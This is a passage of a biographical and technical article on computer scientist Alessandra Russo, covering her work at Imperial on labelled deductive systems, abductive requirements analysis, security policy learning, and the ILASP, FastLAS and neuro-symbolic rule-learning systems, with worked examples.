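# Alessandra Russo: a career in computational logic at Imperial College London

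## Education, appointments and professional service

Alessandra Russo is a computer scientist and Professor in Applied Computational Logic at Imperial College London, where she has spent her academic career since arriving as a doctoral student in 1991. Computational logic is the use of formal logic to represent knowledge and draw conclusions from it by computer. According to her Imperial staff profile, *Professor Alessandra Russo*, she has applied it in areas including security, network management, sensor networks, systems biology and, more recently, healthcare. According to the same profile, she has published over 200 articles on artificial intelligence and software engineering, and her research aims to develop machine learning whose results people can read and check.

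### The logical vocabulary

Most of that work rests on a small stock of ideas. A logic program is a set of if-then rules and facts from which a computer derives conclusions. A program about a café might consist of one rule and one fact:

```
open :- weekday, not holiday.
weekday.
```

The sign ":-" means "if", so the café opens on any weekday that is not a holiday. Deduction draws conclusions from rules and facts. For example, if today is a weekday and not a holiday, the café is open. Abduction uses known rules to find assumptions that would explain an observation. If today is Tuesday and the café is shut, perhaps it is a holiday. Induction finds general rules that account for examples, as when a regular customer works out the opening rule after some months of finding the door open or locked. Only deduction guarantees its conclusion, because a burst pipe would also explain the locked door,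 and a rule worked out in spring may fail in August.

The "not" in the café rule needs some care because the program doesn't say that today is an ordinary working day. Under negation as failure, the computer treats a statement as false when it cannot derive it, much as a traveller who sees no cancellation on the departures board assumes that the train is running. Such conclusions are provisional, because "open" no longer follows once the fact "holiday" is added to the program. Logicians call this reasoning non-monotonic, unlike classical logic, in which an extra premise never removes a conclusion.

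Rules are harder to interpret when they depend on each other in a circle through "not". Suppose that Ann drives if Ben does not, and that Ben drives if Ann does not. An answer set is a stable collection of true statements, meaning that when it is used to settle every "not", the remaining rules produce exactly that collection. This can be tested mechanically by guessing a collection and checking the result. The guess that only Ann drives removes Ben's rule and keeps Ann's, which produces the same guess, and the same holds for Ben alone. The guess that both drive fails because it removes both rules, so neither drives. The guess that neither drives fails because the rules then make both drive. The program therefore has two answer sets, one in which only Ann drives and one in which only Ben does. In answer set programming (ASP), the programmer writes the rules so that the answer sets are the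 solutions to a problem.

### From Bari to a doctorate in logic

Russo took her first degree, a Laurea in computer science, at the University of Bari in June 1990, with full marks and honours. According to her own record on Ciência Vitae, a Portuguese platform for researchers' CVs, her dissertation was about formally representing teaching principles and student models for intelligent tutoring systems, software that adapts its lessons to what a pupil seems to know. She began a PhD in mathematical logic at Imperial in October 1991 and finished it in March 1996. Her supervisors were Dov Gabbay, who had proposed the method that the thesis develops, and Krysia Broda, who later became one of her most frequent co-authors.

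The thesis is in modal logic, which adds the operators "necessarily" (written $\Box$) and "possibly" ($\Diamond$) to ordinary logic. Saul Kripke's standard account interprets these operators using possible worlds and an accessibility relation between them, so that $\Box p$ is true at a world if $p$ is true at every world accessible from it. Broda and Russo (1997) point out in *A Unified Compilation Style Labelled Deductive System for Modal and Substructural Logic* that "normal" modal logics differ from one another only in the properties of the accessibility relation. For example, every world has access to itself in one logic, while access is transitive in another, so that a world has access to whatever its accessible worlds have access to. Traditional proof systems hide this common structure because their rules change from logic to logic.

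In a labelled deductive system, proofs refer explicitly to possible worlds. Every formula has a label, and $p : w$ means that $p$ holds at the world $w$. A separate kind of statement, $R(w,v)$, means that $v$ is accessible from $w$. The inference rules apply to formulas and labels together, so from $\Box p : w$ and $R(w,v)$ one can infer $p : v$. A small, separate first-order theory, the labelling algebra, specifies the properties of $R$.

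The principle $\Box p \rightarrow \Box\Box p$ holds in some modal logics and fails in others, but the rules for $\Box$ are the same in both cases. The difference is whether the labelling algebra contains transitivity. To prove the principle, assume $\Box p : w$, and let $v$ be any world accessible from $w$ and $u$ any world accessible from $v$. With transitivity, $R(w,v)$ and $R(v,u)$ yield $R(w,u)$, and so $p : u$. Since $u$ was arbitrary, $\Box p : v$ follows, and since $v$ was arbitrary too, so does $\Box\Box p : w$. Without transitivity, $R(w,u)$ does not follow and the proof stops there.

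This uniformity was the main contribution of Russo's doctoral work. *Generalising Propositional Modal Logic Using Labelled Deductive Systems* (Russo 1996) describes a natural deduction system, which builds proofs from temporary assumptions as the derivation above does. Every rule in it applies to every logic that can be formed from the basic system K and the five usual extra axioms. Russo also broadened the definition of a modal theory, which is conventionally a set of formulas taken to hold at one actual world. *Modal labelled deductive systems* (Russo 1995) replaces this set with a "configuration" of several "local actual worlds", each with its own formulas, and states explicitly which worlds are accessible from which. She proved the system sound (everything it derives follows) and complete (it derives everything that follows), and showed that her semantics agrees with Kripke's in the ordinary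 case, where the starting configuration is a single point. She only sketched rules for modal logic with quantifiers such as "all" and "some".

Sources give different titles for the thesis. Some biographical accounts call it "Modal Labelled Deductive Systems", but that is the title of the 99-page departmental report of October 1995. Broda and Russo cite the thesis as "Modal Logics as Labelled Deductive Systems" in their 1997 report, and Russo's CV gives almost the same title, with "Logic" in the singular. The 1997 version is more likely to be right because Broda, who co-wrote that report a year after the degree, was one of the thesis supervisors.

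Broda and Russo also applied the method to logics outside the thesis. One was the "logic of elsewhere", in which a world has access to every world except itself. An earlier proof system for that logic had needed special rules for its operators. Theirs needed none, because one line in the labelling algebra defined accessibility as inequality. They also translated the system into a form suitable for Otter, a general-purpose theorem prover, and used it to prove that if $p$ is true here and everywhere else, then $\Box\Box p$ is true here. In the same report they treated linear logic, in which a proof has to use each assumption exactly once, by reading labels as resources instead of worlds.

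In *Compiled Labelled Deductive Systems* (2004), Broda, Gabbay and colleagues, including Russo, extended the framework to conditional and fuzzy logics and argued that it fits any logic whose semantics can be axiomatised in first-order logic. This work is theoretical, but Broda and Russo had already hinted at her next subject in the 1997 report, where they suggested that a configuration could describe a message-passing system, with a label for each component and accessibility statements for the permitted connections.

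### Appointments up to 2020

Accounts differ on when Russo started work at Imperial as a research associate. *Head of the Department of Computing* (2024), Imperial College London's notice of her appointment to the headship, gives 1995. Other accounts, which draw on an early CV, give 1997. The earlier date falls before the end of her doctorate, so she may have held more than one contract, though this is only a guess. In that case both dates could be correct.

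Russo became a lecturer in March 2001. Imperial's notice omits her next two promotions, and the only dates for them come from her Ciência Vitae record, which lists the grades in Portuguese as "Professor Auxiliar" from October 2006 and "Professor Associado" from October 2010. These were probably senior lecturer and reader, the two grades that British universities then commonly had between lecturer and professor. The research group she leads, SPIKE (Structured and Probabilistic Intelligent Knowledge Engineering), also dates from 2010. She became Professor of Applied Computational Logic in October 2016.

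Russo's administrative posts in the department followed or overlapped with her chair. Imperial College London names two, Director of Postgraduate Research and Deputy Head of Department "since 2020", but it is unclear whether the year applies to both. She became Head of Department in 2024.

Russo's CV lists eighteen doctoral projects she has supervised, the earliest two from 2001, the year of her lectureship. One of those combined abductive with inductive learning, and the other analysed policies, the rules that govern how a computer system behaves. The projects that started in 2018 or later are mostly on machine learning, including explainable AI and clinical decision support. According to Imperial College London's *Teaching*, she has taught object-oriented programming and data structures to first-year students, and logic-based learning, which is close to her own research, to third-year undergraduates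 and master's students. She earlier taught a course on software design and formal specification. In 2011 she received the Rector's Award for Excellence in Teaching, a college-wide prize.

### Journals, conferences and visiting posts

The lists of professional activities on Russo's Imperial College London website describe as current the posts she held in about 2015. She was then editor-in-chief of *IET Software*, a journal of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, and associate editor of *ACM Computing Surveys*, which publishes long review articles on all parts of computing. She gives no starting year for either post. Both had ended by the time of a later biography, *Professor Alessandra Russo*, on the website of the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, a doctoral training centre that she co-directs.

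By then her editorial work had moved to *Theory and Practice of Logic Programming*, where she became area editor for "Logic and Machine Learning" on 1 January 2021, according to the Association for Logic Programming's *TPLP Changes* (2020). The area had until then been called "Inductive Logic Programming and Multi-relational Data Mining", and the new name put her specialty, machine learning whose output is a logic program, under a broader heading. She had also been a guest editor several times, including for a 2018 issue of *Machine Learning* on inductive logic programming, with James Cussens, and for two 2020 issues from the International Conference on Logic Programming, with Francesco Ricca.

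Her conference posts alternate between the two fields. When Imperial hosted POLICY, the IEEE symposium on policies for distributed systems and networks, in 2009, she managed its finances, and she was programme chair of the 2011 meeting in Pisa. In 2016 she co-chaired the International Conference on Inductive Logic Programming in London. She then held posts at two software engineering conferences, including Fundamental Approaches to Software Engineering, held in Thessaloniki in April 2018. ETAPS's *FASE 2018* lists her and Andy Schürr of the Technical University of Darmstadt as its programme chairs.

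The bibliographic database dblp lists her as one of four editors of the following year's *Proceedings of the ACM Joint Meeting on European Software Engineering*, from ESEC/FSE, a large joint European and American software engineering conference in Tallinn. Dumas and Pfahl signed *Welcome to ESEC/FSE 2019* as general chairs, so the other two editors, Russo and Sven Apel, were probably the programme chairs. In 2023 she returned to logic programming as joint general chair of that field's international conference, with her Imperial colleague Francesca Toni.

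Russo reviewed submissions for both AI and software engineering conferences before she took on chairing roles. Imperial College London's *Programme Committee Member*, a list of the committees on which she served as a reviewer, runs from 2000 to 2016. It includes the general AI conference IJCAI in 2003, 2013 and 2015, along with meetings on knowledge representation and inductive logic programming. In software engineering, she reviewed for the Brazilian software engineering symposium every year from 2000 to 2008, a requirements engineering conference in 2007 and 2008, and the Foundations of Software Engineering conference in 2015 and 2016. A few workshops covered both fields, including one on "artificial intelligence synergies in software engineering" from 2012 to 2014. The latest entries in her CV record are mostly in AI and logic, with four such conferences in 2021 after the International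 Conference on Software Engineering in 2020.

Russo co-chaired the British Computer Society's specialist group on requirements engineering, which means working out what a software system should do. In 2002 she organised two workshops for the group, one on using formal models to understand requirements better. She sat on a review panel of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder, in 2005, and was an examiner for the Open University's master's programme in computing from 2011 to 2016.

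She was an invited associate professor in the artificial intelligence group of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, in Tokyo, in 2008 and 2010. In 2008 she also returned to Bari as an invited associate professor in its software engineering laboratory. Between 2010 and 2015 she published repeatedly with Ken Satoh of the Tokyo institute, on agents that start reasoning before their information is complete, on learning the norms that govern an organisation, and on inferring legal rules from past cases.

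Imperial College London's *Awards & Invited Talks* lists a prize for the best application paper at the 2002 International Conference on Logic Programming and a place on the best-paper shortlist at the 2012 International Conference on Software Engineering. Russo is also a Fellow of the BCS, though her published biographies do not say when she was elected.

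## Logic for software requirements and security policies

By the end of the 1990s Russo had begun to apply logic to requirements specifications, the documents that state how a planned system must behave. Errors in them are usually cheaper to correct before developers write the software. She first worked on this with Bashar Nuseibeh, a specialist in requirements engineering. In *Using Abduction to Evolve Inconsistent Requirements Specification*, Nuseibeh and Russo (1999) dealt with specifications that contradict themselves. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so they used quasi-classical logic, which allows useful reasoning to continue despite contradictions. They then adapted abduction to generate changes that remove some contradictions and leave others in place.

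### Finding faults by abduction

*An Abductive Approach for Analysing Event-Based Requirements Specifications* (Russo, Miller and colleagues, 2001) used abduction to look for unnoticed faults. Russo wrote it with Rob Miller of University College London, Nuseibeh, by then at the Open University, and Jeff Kramer of Imperial. According to the Association for Logic Programming, a conference version won the Best Applications Paper Award at the 2002 International Conference on Logic Programming in Copenhagen.

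The method starts from the Event Calculus, a logic of change that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. Its basic elements are events and fluents, which are properties that can be true at one time and false at another. The engineer writes rules about which events make a fluent true or false. General axioms add that a fluent keeps its value until some event changes it, so the engineer need not list everything that an event leaves alone. A specification for a microwave oven might have four rules:

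```
start makes "heating" true, if the door is closed.
stop makes "heating" false.
open makes "door open" true.
close makes "door open" false.
```

The engineer also states a safety property, which must always hold. In this example, the property is that the oven never heats while the door is open. The rules don't specify which events happen or when, so they cover every possible sequence of events, and testing the sequences one by one would never end.

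Russo and her co-authors instead treated a violation as if someone had observed it, and searched for an explanation. If $D$ is the system description and $I$ the property, the program looks for a set of assumptions $\Delta$, consistent with $D$, such that

$$D \cup \Delta \models \neg I$$

which means that the description and the assumptions together entail a violation. The assumptions concern only the current state and the events that happen in it. For the oven, the search succeeds: the oven is heating, the door is closed, and someone opens it. No rule makes "heating" false at that point, so the oven goes on heating with the door open. This counterexample leads the engineer straight to the missing rule, that opening the door stops the heating.

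With that rule added, the search fails. Assume that only one event happens at a time. The oven can be heating at the next moment only if it was heating already or someone has just pressed start, and the door can be open only if it was open already or someone has just opened it. That leaves four combinations to check:

- If the oven was already heating with the door open, the property had already failed.
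- If the oven was heating and someone opened the door, the new rule stopped the heating.
- If the door was open and someone pressed start, nothing happened.
- Nobody can have pressed start and opened the door at once, because those are two events.

No single step leads from a safe state to an unsafe one, so if the oven is safe when its owner first plugs it in, it stays safe after any number of events. This is mathematical induction, which is a form of deduction despite its name. Russo and colleagues proved that, in general, a safety property always holds if and only if it holds at the start and a step from an arbitrary "current" moment to the "next" preserves it. The search therefore considers two moments instead of infinitely many, and it always terminates.

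A failed search for a counterexample proves that a system is safe only if the search procedure is complete and the system is deterministic. A complete procedure finds a counterexample whenever one exists, and they proved that theirs is complete. If an event can turn out in two ways, as when someone tosses a coin, no assumptions about the current state force the bad outcome, although it may still happen. The search would then fail even though the system isn't safe.

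Their case study was a car's cruise control, which earlier researchers had specified in a table. The system has four modes (Off, Inactive, Cruise and Override), and each row of the table gives the conditions for moving from one to another. Where no row applies, the mode stays the same. One of the properties was that in Cruise the engine must be running and the brake must be off. The tool, written in Prolog, found a counterexample in which the car is in Cruise and going too fast when the driver brakes. The table's row for leaving Cruise on braking applied only if the car was not going too fast, so in this case cruise control stayed on with the brake pressed. A reader checking the table row by row could easily miss that a row was missing.

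Russo and her colleagues left the choice of repair to the engineer, who could add the missing row, weaken the property, or add a new property that the system is never in Cruise when the car is going too fast. The new property would not have been enough by itself, because the table lets the driver switch cruise control on even when the car is going too fast. The next run would have found a violation of the new property instead.

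The evidence for the method is one small example, a single table with seven conditions. The search can start from any state that satisfies the properties, so it sometimes reports a fault in a state that the system never reaches. But the engineer doesn't need to know the system's initial state, which the model checkers of the time required. A later project by other researchers shows why the reduction to two moments matters. *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements with Event Calculus* (2024) applies abduction to a pump that gives patients pain relief. It treats time as continuous, and an unrestricted search for overdoses did not terminate. The researchers had to fix the sequence of events in advance and let the program vary only the dose limits. With these restrictions, the program still found four ways an overdose could occur.

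No source records who did what on the 2001 paper, but earlier publications give some idea. Miller had written with Murray Shanahan about the Event Calculus in classical logic, the form the method uses. Nuseibeh had worked with Russo on requirements and abduction, and Kramer had co-written a textbook on modelling concurrent systems.

### Learning what is missing

A counterexample shows the engineer that something is wrong, but the engineer must still work out the repair by hand. *Combining abductive reasoning and inductive learning to evolve requirements specifications*, a 2002 report by d'Avila Garcez, Russo and colleagues, proposed a cycle of analysis and revision in which diagnosing one fault helps to produce the next version of the specification. Over the following decade Russo developed this idea with Kramer, Dalal Alrajeh of Imperial, and Sebastian Uchitel, who worked at both Imperial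 and the University of Buenos Aires. Alrajeh was lead author of the main papers.

In their version, a program called a model checker finds the faults by exploring the states a system can reach and returning a trace, a sequence of events that breaks a given property. Inductive learning from examples is then used to repair them. Alrajeh, Russo and Uchitel (2006), in *Inferring Operational Requirements from Scenarios and Goal Models Using Inductive Learning*, sketched this combination for a mine pump, and Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues (2009), in *Learning operational requirements from goal models*, developed it into a tool-based method.

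Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues (2013), in *Elaborating Requirements Using Model Checking and Inductive Learning*, illustrate the method with a flight control system. The goal is that reverse thrust, which slows a plane after landing, comes on whenever the plane is moving on the runway. The model checker returns a trace in which the plane lands and its wheels turn, but reverse thrust is still off after two clock ticks. The engineer marks where the trace goes wrong and supplies a similar one that goes right. The learner then looks for a requirement that excludes the bad trace and permits the good one, such as requiring the system to enable reverse thrust once the wheel sensor is active. The engineer adds it and runs the model checker again. The learned requirement depends on which good traces the engineer supplies. If they are all ordinary landings, for example, the learner may produce a rule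 that also forbids reverse thrust in an emergency deceleration.

*Generating Obstacle Conditions for Requirements Completeness* (2012), by Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues, removed the need to write good traces by hand. The new co-author was Axel van Lamsweerde of the Université catholique de Louvain, who had developed a way of analysing "obstacles", conditions under which a system fails to meet a goal. His technique had no supporting software, and the 2001 report had already suggested that abduction might automate it. Russo's 2012 best-paper shortlisting was presumably for this paper, although Imperial College London does not name it.

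Their small example is a train that must stop when the signal is set to stop. The engineer knows that a train stops only if the driver responds and only if the signal is visible. The method then works as follows.

1. The model checker looks for a trace that breaks the goal. It finds one in which the signal is set to stop and the driver ignores it.
2. The model checker then tests the opposite claim, that the train never stops after a stop signal. The trace that breaks this claim is one in which the system works, with the signal set to stop and the train stopping. Simply negating the goal would not do, because it could yield a trace in which nobody ever sets the signal to stop and the goal holds trivially.
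3. The learner receives both traces, along with the goal as a rule with a gap in it:

```
train_stops_next :- stop_signal, not obstructed.
```

Nothing yet defines "obstructed", so negation as failure makes it false, and the program wrongly predicts that the train stops in both traces. The learner has to find a definition that blocks the prediction in the failing trace and leaves it alone in the working one. In simplified form, it produces this:

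```
obstructed :- stop_signal, not driver_responds_next.
```

4. The engineer accepts the obstacle, adds its negation to the known facts and starts again. The second round finds the invisible signal. The third finds no violation, so the list is complete relative to what the engineer has said about the world.

The main test case was the London Ambulance Service, whose dispatch system had well-documented failures. The tool found every obstacle that an earlier analysis had derived by hand, and some that the analysis had missed. One goal was for an ambulance to reach an incident within 11 minutes of setting out, and a new obstacle to it was the dispatcher withdrawing the ambulance's assignment on the way. Alrajeh and colleagues link this to wrong allocations described in the official inquiry into the failures.

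This is good evidence that the tool can replace tedious manual work, though it comes from one system and a list that the team already had. The learner also produced obstacles that were too general, such as an unresponsive driver when the signal was not set to stop. Adding more working traces reduced the problem. One of the published ambulance obstacles looks wrong for a similar reason. It is labelled as a patient not receiving critical care, but its formula describes a patient who never critically needs the resource, which is no obstacle to treatment. The patient needs a resource in the working trace but not in the failing one, so the learner probably picked up an accidental difference. Engineers therefore still have to judge each suggestion, as the method requires. In 2016 the same five authors, including Alrajeh and van Lamsweerde, moved on to revising the goals themselves in *Risk-driven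 revision of requirements models*.

Russo and Uchitel also worked together on a European Union staff exchange between Argentina and Europe on logic and formal methods. Imperial College London lists Russo as the exchange's principal investigator and Uchitel as its contact.

### Security policies with Jorge Lobo

Policies raise much the same questions as requirements. Suppose a hospital lets doctors read patient records and bars visiting staff from reading them. Each rule is reasonable, but they conflict for a visiting doctor. An abductive search for a request that the policy both permits and forbids would find that case.

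Russo's main partner on policies was Jorge Lobo, of the Catalan research institute ICREA and Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. They worked together under the International Technology Alliance, a research programme of the UK Ministry of Defence and the US Army Research Laboratory. Imperial College London describes two projects with Russo as principal investigator, both with IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Centre. One was about secure wireless networks to connect the forces of several countries in coalition operations. The other was about "tactical clouds", shared computing for forces in the field. This project aimed to let security policies adapt without central control, and to split up network functions such as firewalls so they could run on limited equipment. Peng Liu of Pennsylvania State University was also a partner in it.

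Both used a declarative approach, in which engineers state what should hold and the computers work out how to achieve it. For example, a rule might be that A can reach C if A has a link to B and B can reach C. Each machine applies the rule to its own links and passes its conclusions to its neighbours. If a link fails, the machines recompute the routes without anyone having to rewrite the program, which suits a network that machines join and leave.

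Later work focused on learning policies rather than writing them. Imperial College London's list of SPIKE publications includes a 2019 framework for learning policies in coalition systems and Polisma (2020), which learns access-control policies from records of past decisions. Russo and Lobo developed Polisma with Amani Abu Jabal, Elisa Bertino, Mark Law, Seraphin Calo and Dinesh Verma. Its policies are "attribute-based", meaning that access depends on properties such as a person's job or department rather than on a list of names.

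*FLAP* (2020), a related paper by six of the seven, outlines how Polisma works. Polisma first mines the log for associations between people and resources and turns them into rules. If a log shows Ann repeatedly opening the charts of patients on ward 3, the first rule might cover only Ann and those charts. Polisma then generalises each rule, using statistically significant attributes and background information such as staff directories. The generalised rule might let nurses open the charts of patients on their own ward. For past decisions that no rule covers, Polisma trains a statistical classifier and uses its output to generate extra rules.

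Polisma gives a weaker assurance than the 2001 method. A completed abductive search proves that a property holds in every case the specification allows, but Polisma learns from a log, which contains only the requests people made and may include mistaken decisions. The learned policy therefore still needs checking. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) cites both Polisma and newer work that uses large language models to derive access policies.

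## The SPIKE group and its rule-learning systems

The methods for repairing requirements depended on a program that could find general rules in examples, and Russo's group, SPIKE, has devoted much of its work to building such programs. As of 2026, the group's website lists three principal investigators (Russo, Dalal Alrajeh and Krysia Broda), one postdoctoral researcher and ten doctoral students. Its *Alumni* page shows that Alrajeh was a doctoral student there from 2005 to 2009. The list goes back to 2002, eight years before the group was founded, so it evidently includes people who studied with its members before the group had a name.

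Russo received Imperial's President's Award for Research Supervision in 2020, when the group had 14 doctoral students. In *Department of Computing researchers receive President’s Awards for Excellence*, Idle quotes her as calling supervision "the part of my work that I enjoy the most".

Doctoral students helped develop several of the group's systems. Oliver Ray, a student from 2002 to 2005, worked with Broda and Russo to develop HAIL, which combined abduction with induction. Domenico Corapi, a student from 2008 to 2011, worked with Russo on ASPAL, which turns a learning problem into an answer set program and passes it to a standard solver. Mark Law, a student from 2013 to 2018, developed ILASP (Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs) with Russo and Broda, and has since co-written many of the group's papers on learning.

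### How ILASP learns

ILASP is the main system for learning from answer sets, the form of inductive logic programming that learns answer set programs. In *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, Law, Russo and Broda (2020) divide a learning task into three parts. The background knowledge $B$ is a program the user already has. The rule space is a finite list of rules the learner may use, and a hypothesis $H$ is any selection from it, so ten rules allow $2^{10}$, or 1,024, hypotheses. Each example contains two sets of statements, the inclusions and the exclusions.

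A hypothesis $H$ covers a positive example if $B$ and $H$ together have at least one answer set that contains all the inclusions and none of the exclusions. It covers a negative example if they have no such answer set.

Suppose that $B$ says that a and b are birds and that b is a penguin. One positive example includes flies(a) and excludes flies(b). The rule space contains three rules, in which X stands for any individual:

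```
flies(X) :- bird(X).
flies(X) :- bird(X), penguin(X).
flies(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X).
```

"Birds fly" fails because $b$ also flies in its only answer set. "Penguins fly" fails because $b$ flies and $a$ does not. "Birds that are not penguins fly" succeeds because $a$ flies, since nothing in $B$ makes it a penguin, and $b$ does not.

Real examples may contain mistakes, so the user can give each one a penalty, which a hypothesis pays if it leaves that example uncovered. ILASP then looks for the hypothesis with the lowest score:

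$$\text{score}(H) = |H| + \text{total penalty of the uncovered examples}$$

Here $|H|$, the length of the hypothesis, is the number of conclusions and conditions in its rules. If the penalty is 10, "birds fly" scores 2 + 10 = 12, and "birds that are not penguins fly" scores 3. The empty hypothesis scores 10, so learning nothing would be better than learning that all birds fly.

If the penalty were 2, the empty hypothesis would score 2, and ILASP would choose it over the correct rule. A second example of the same kind would raise that score to 4, and ILASP would choose the correct rule again. ILASP can therefore ignore an isolated mistake and still learn a pattern that several examples share.

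An example needs only one suitable answer set, which lets ILASP learn programs that describe several possible outcomes. Law and colleagues illustrate this with three coins that are tossed together twice, landing heads, tails, heads the first time and heads, heads, tails the second. Each result is a positive example. ILASP learns that a coin lands heads if it does not land tails, and tails if it does not land heads. Given only one of the results, it would have learned three facts recording how the coins fell, because that program is shorter. The first coin landed heads both times, but the learned rules allow it to land tails. If the user adds a negative example containing tails for that coin, ILASP adds the fact that the coin lands heads.

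### From ILASP1 to ILASP4

ILASP is a series of algorithms, each of which removed a bottleneck in the one before. ILASP1 (2014) was slow when there were negative examples, because it listed every hypothesis of a given length that covered the positive examples but failed a negative one, and excluded them one at a time. ILASP2 (2015) instead identified the unwanted answer set and excluded every hypothesis that produced it. It could also learn a person's preferences in the form of weak constraints, which are rules that rank answer sets from better to worse.

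*Iterative Learning of Answer Set Programs from Context Dependent Examples* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2016) lets each example carry its own background facts. Suppose someone goes out on a dry day and stays in on a rainy one. If "raining" were part of the shared background knowledge, it would be raining in both examples, and no hypothesis could explain the difference. When the fact belongs only to the second example, the learner finds the rule "go out if it is not raining".

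The same paper introduced ILASP2i, which starts with an empty hypothesis, finds an example that the hypothesis fails to cover, learns a new hypothesis using only the failures collected so far, and repeats until nothing fails. Many examples support the same rule, so the collection usually stays small. In a test on choices between journeys, ILASP2i was over 100 times faster than ILASP2 with 200 examples and used less than a hundredth of the memory. Its accuracy in predicting preferences levelled off at about 85%, and rose to about 93% when examples could also record that two journeys were equally good. However, the travellers were simulated and their preferences came from the same set of rules that ILASP2i searched, so real travellers would probably be harder to predict.

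ILASP2i performs poorly when examples may be wrong. A hypothesis can remain the best choice despite the penalty for one uncovered example, so the program may have to collect many similar examples before their combined penalty forces a change. ILASP3, released in 2017, extracts more information from each uncovered example by working out which rules a hypothesis must contain or avoid to cover it. In the bird example, the hypothesis must contain "birds that are not penguins fly" and neither of the other two rules. ILASP3 then checks which other examples depend on the same condition, so one analysis can apply to many examples.

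These conditions can become very long, so ILASP4 accepts shorter ones that are necessary but may not be sufficient, such as "the hypothesis contains a rule that makes a fly". It may have to return to the same example later, but each step is quicker.

*Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming* (Law, 2021) compared the ILASP versions on learning what makes a graph Hamiltonian, meaning that some route along its edges visits every node once and returns to the start. With 60 graphs, 5% of them wrongly labelled, ILASP2i took 237 seconds, ILASP3 took 36 and the faster of two ILASP4 variants took 6. With 120 graphs, ILASP2i exceeded the 30-minute limit, while that ILASP4 variant took 22 seconds. In a separate test on graphs of up to four nodes, ILASP3 and ILASP4 reached an accuracy of well over 90% even with a fifth of the labels wrong. However, ILASP2i was faster than both ILASP4 variants on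 two tasks with no labelling errors, in which an agent learned the rules for moving around a grid.

### FastLAS and the cost of a large rule space

Every version of ILASP described in 2020 begins by listing every rule in the rule space. That is easy for three rules about birds, but if a rule may include or omit each of 20 conditions, there are more than a million possible rules. FastLAS, which the group presented in 2020, avoids this by starting from the examples. In *FastLAS*, Law, Russo and colleagues describe how the system first builds the most specific rules that would explain each example. It then looks for shorter rules that cover several examples, and drops further conditions where this improves the score.

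In the bird example, the most specific rule that makes bird a fly is already correct, since dropping "not penguin" would make bird b fly too. Law and colleagues proved that the much smaller set of rules that remains contains at least one best hypothesis whenever the task has a solution.

They compared FastLAS with ILASP3 on two real datasets using the F1 score, which combines the share of a system's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

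| Task | System | Time | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting sentences into phrases (500 examples) | ILASP3 | 1,051 s | 0.777 |
| | FastLAS | 4.5 s | 0.768 |
| Detecting when people in a video meet | ILASP3 | 523 s | 0.837 |
| | FastLAS | 264 s | 0.907 |

FastLAS was over 200 times faster on the sentences, with no statistically significant difference in F1 score. On the video data it also found better rules. ILASP3 could only run with a rule space cut down by hand to 3,370 rules, whereas FastLAS searched a space of more than $2^{44}$ rules, or about 18 trillion, and learned rules that were outside ILASP3's space. OLED, a rival system that does not guarantee finding the best hypothesis, took only 107 seconds on the video task but scored 0.792.

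FastLAS also lets users define what counts as a good rule through a scoring function. Short rules tend to be general, and in access control a general rule may let too many people in. On access records from a project management system, a scoring function that encouraged general rules raised the share of legitimate requests that were accepted from 90.5% to 99.1%, but lowered the share of accepted requests that were legitimate from 95.1% to 91.7%. That trade-off might suit a hospital in an emergency but not a bank.

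FastLAS gains its speed by being less general. The first version could not learn recursive rules, which define a concept partly in terms of itself, or programs with several answer sets. SPIKE Research Group's *FastLAS*, the system's web page, describes that version as "not nearly as general as ILASP". A second release in 2021 could learn rules for concepts that the examples don't mention directly, but it still could not learn recursive rules or preferences. The system remains in use. D'Asaro's *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* (2026) gives worked examples for version 2.2.0. D'Asaro did not help develop FastLAS but has co-written a paper with Law and Russo.

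Imperial College London describes ILASP as the "most expressive, powerful, and robust" current system for learning interpretable models from labelled data. Of these claims, "most expressive" has the best support, at least among systems that learn answer set programs. Most earlier ones, including ASPAL, required only that the examples hold in at least one answer set. Such systems cannot learn a constraint, a rule that only removes answer sets, because no example can rule out extra answer sets. A few other systems required the examples to hold in every answer set, and there are different programs that they cannot learn.

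In 2018 Law, Russo and Broda proved that learning answer set programs in general requires both kinds of test, and that ILASP's framework can learn any such program. The learned program may differ from the intended one, but either can replace the other inside a larger program without changing the larger program's answer sets. Law adds the condition "resources permitting", and notes that the software did not yet support some features of the language. The proof does not cover systems that learn Prolog, an older logic programming language with features, such as lists, that answer set programming lacks.

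The results on data with wrong labels support the word "robust". "Powerful" is harder to defend, because expressiveness is of little use when the space of possible rules is too large to write out, and on the video data the less expressive system learned better rules.

ILASP has also led to a research and development company, ILASP Limited, which works on AI for safety and critical decisions. Law leads it, and Russo is its senior research adviser.

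### Learning rules from images

ILASP and FastLAS learn from examples written as logical statements, such as "b is a penguin", and cannot learn directly from a photograph of b. Since 2018 Russo has worked mainly on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical rules or reasoning. She developed two neuro-symbolic systems in a project with Law, Jorge Lobo and Daniel Cunnington, an IBM researcher who was a SPIKE doctoral student from 2020 to 2025.

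*FFNSL* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2021) starts with a neural network that can already recognise the objects in the images. In one task, four people each play a card, and the highest card in the first player's suit wins. The network identifies the rank and suit of each card, and the program turns its answers into examples from which ILASP or FastLAS has to learn how the game is won. The more confident the network is, the higher the penalty for leaving an example uncovered.

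But a network can be confident and wrong, for instance when the cards have an unfamiliar design. Cunnington and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the images with cards from other decks. Across their four tasks, FFNSL was more accurate than random forests and neural networks given the same amount of data, until about 80% of the test images were unfamiliar.

NSIL, which Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data*, introduced, does not need a trained network. Its training data might include a picture of a 2 and a picture of a 1 with the label 3. Nothing says which digits the pictures show, or that the label is their sum. The network needs the rule to learn the digits, and the rule learner needs the digits to find the rule. NSIL gets round this by improving both in turns:

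1. The rule learner proposes a rule that can produce every label in the data.
2. The network trains on the assumption that this rule is correct. If the rule is addition, the label 3 allows the readings 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 3 and 0. Each picture leaves several possibilities open, but thousands of pairs together narrow them down.
3. The program checks its predictions against the labels. Frequent errors on a label give more weight to examples that count against the current rule. Confident readings by the network give more weight to examples that agree with them.
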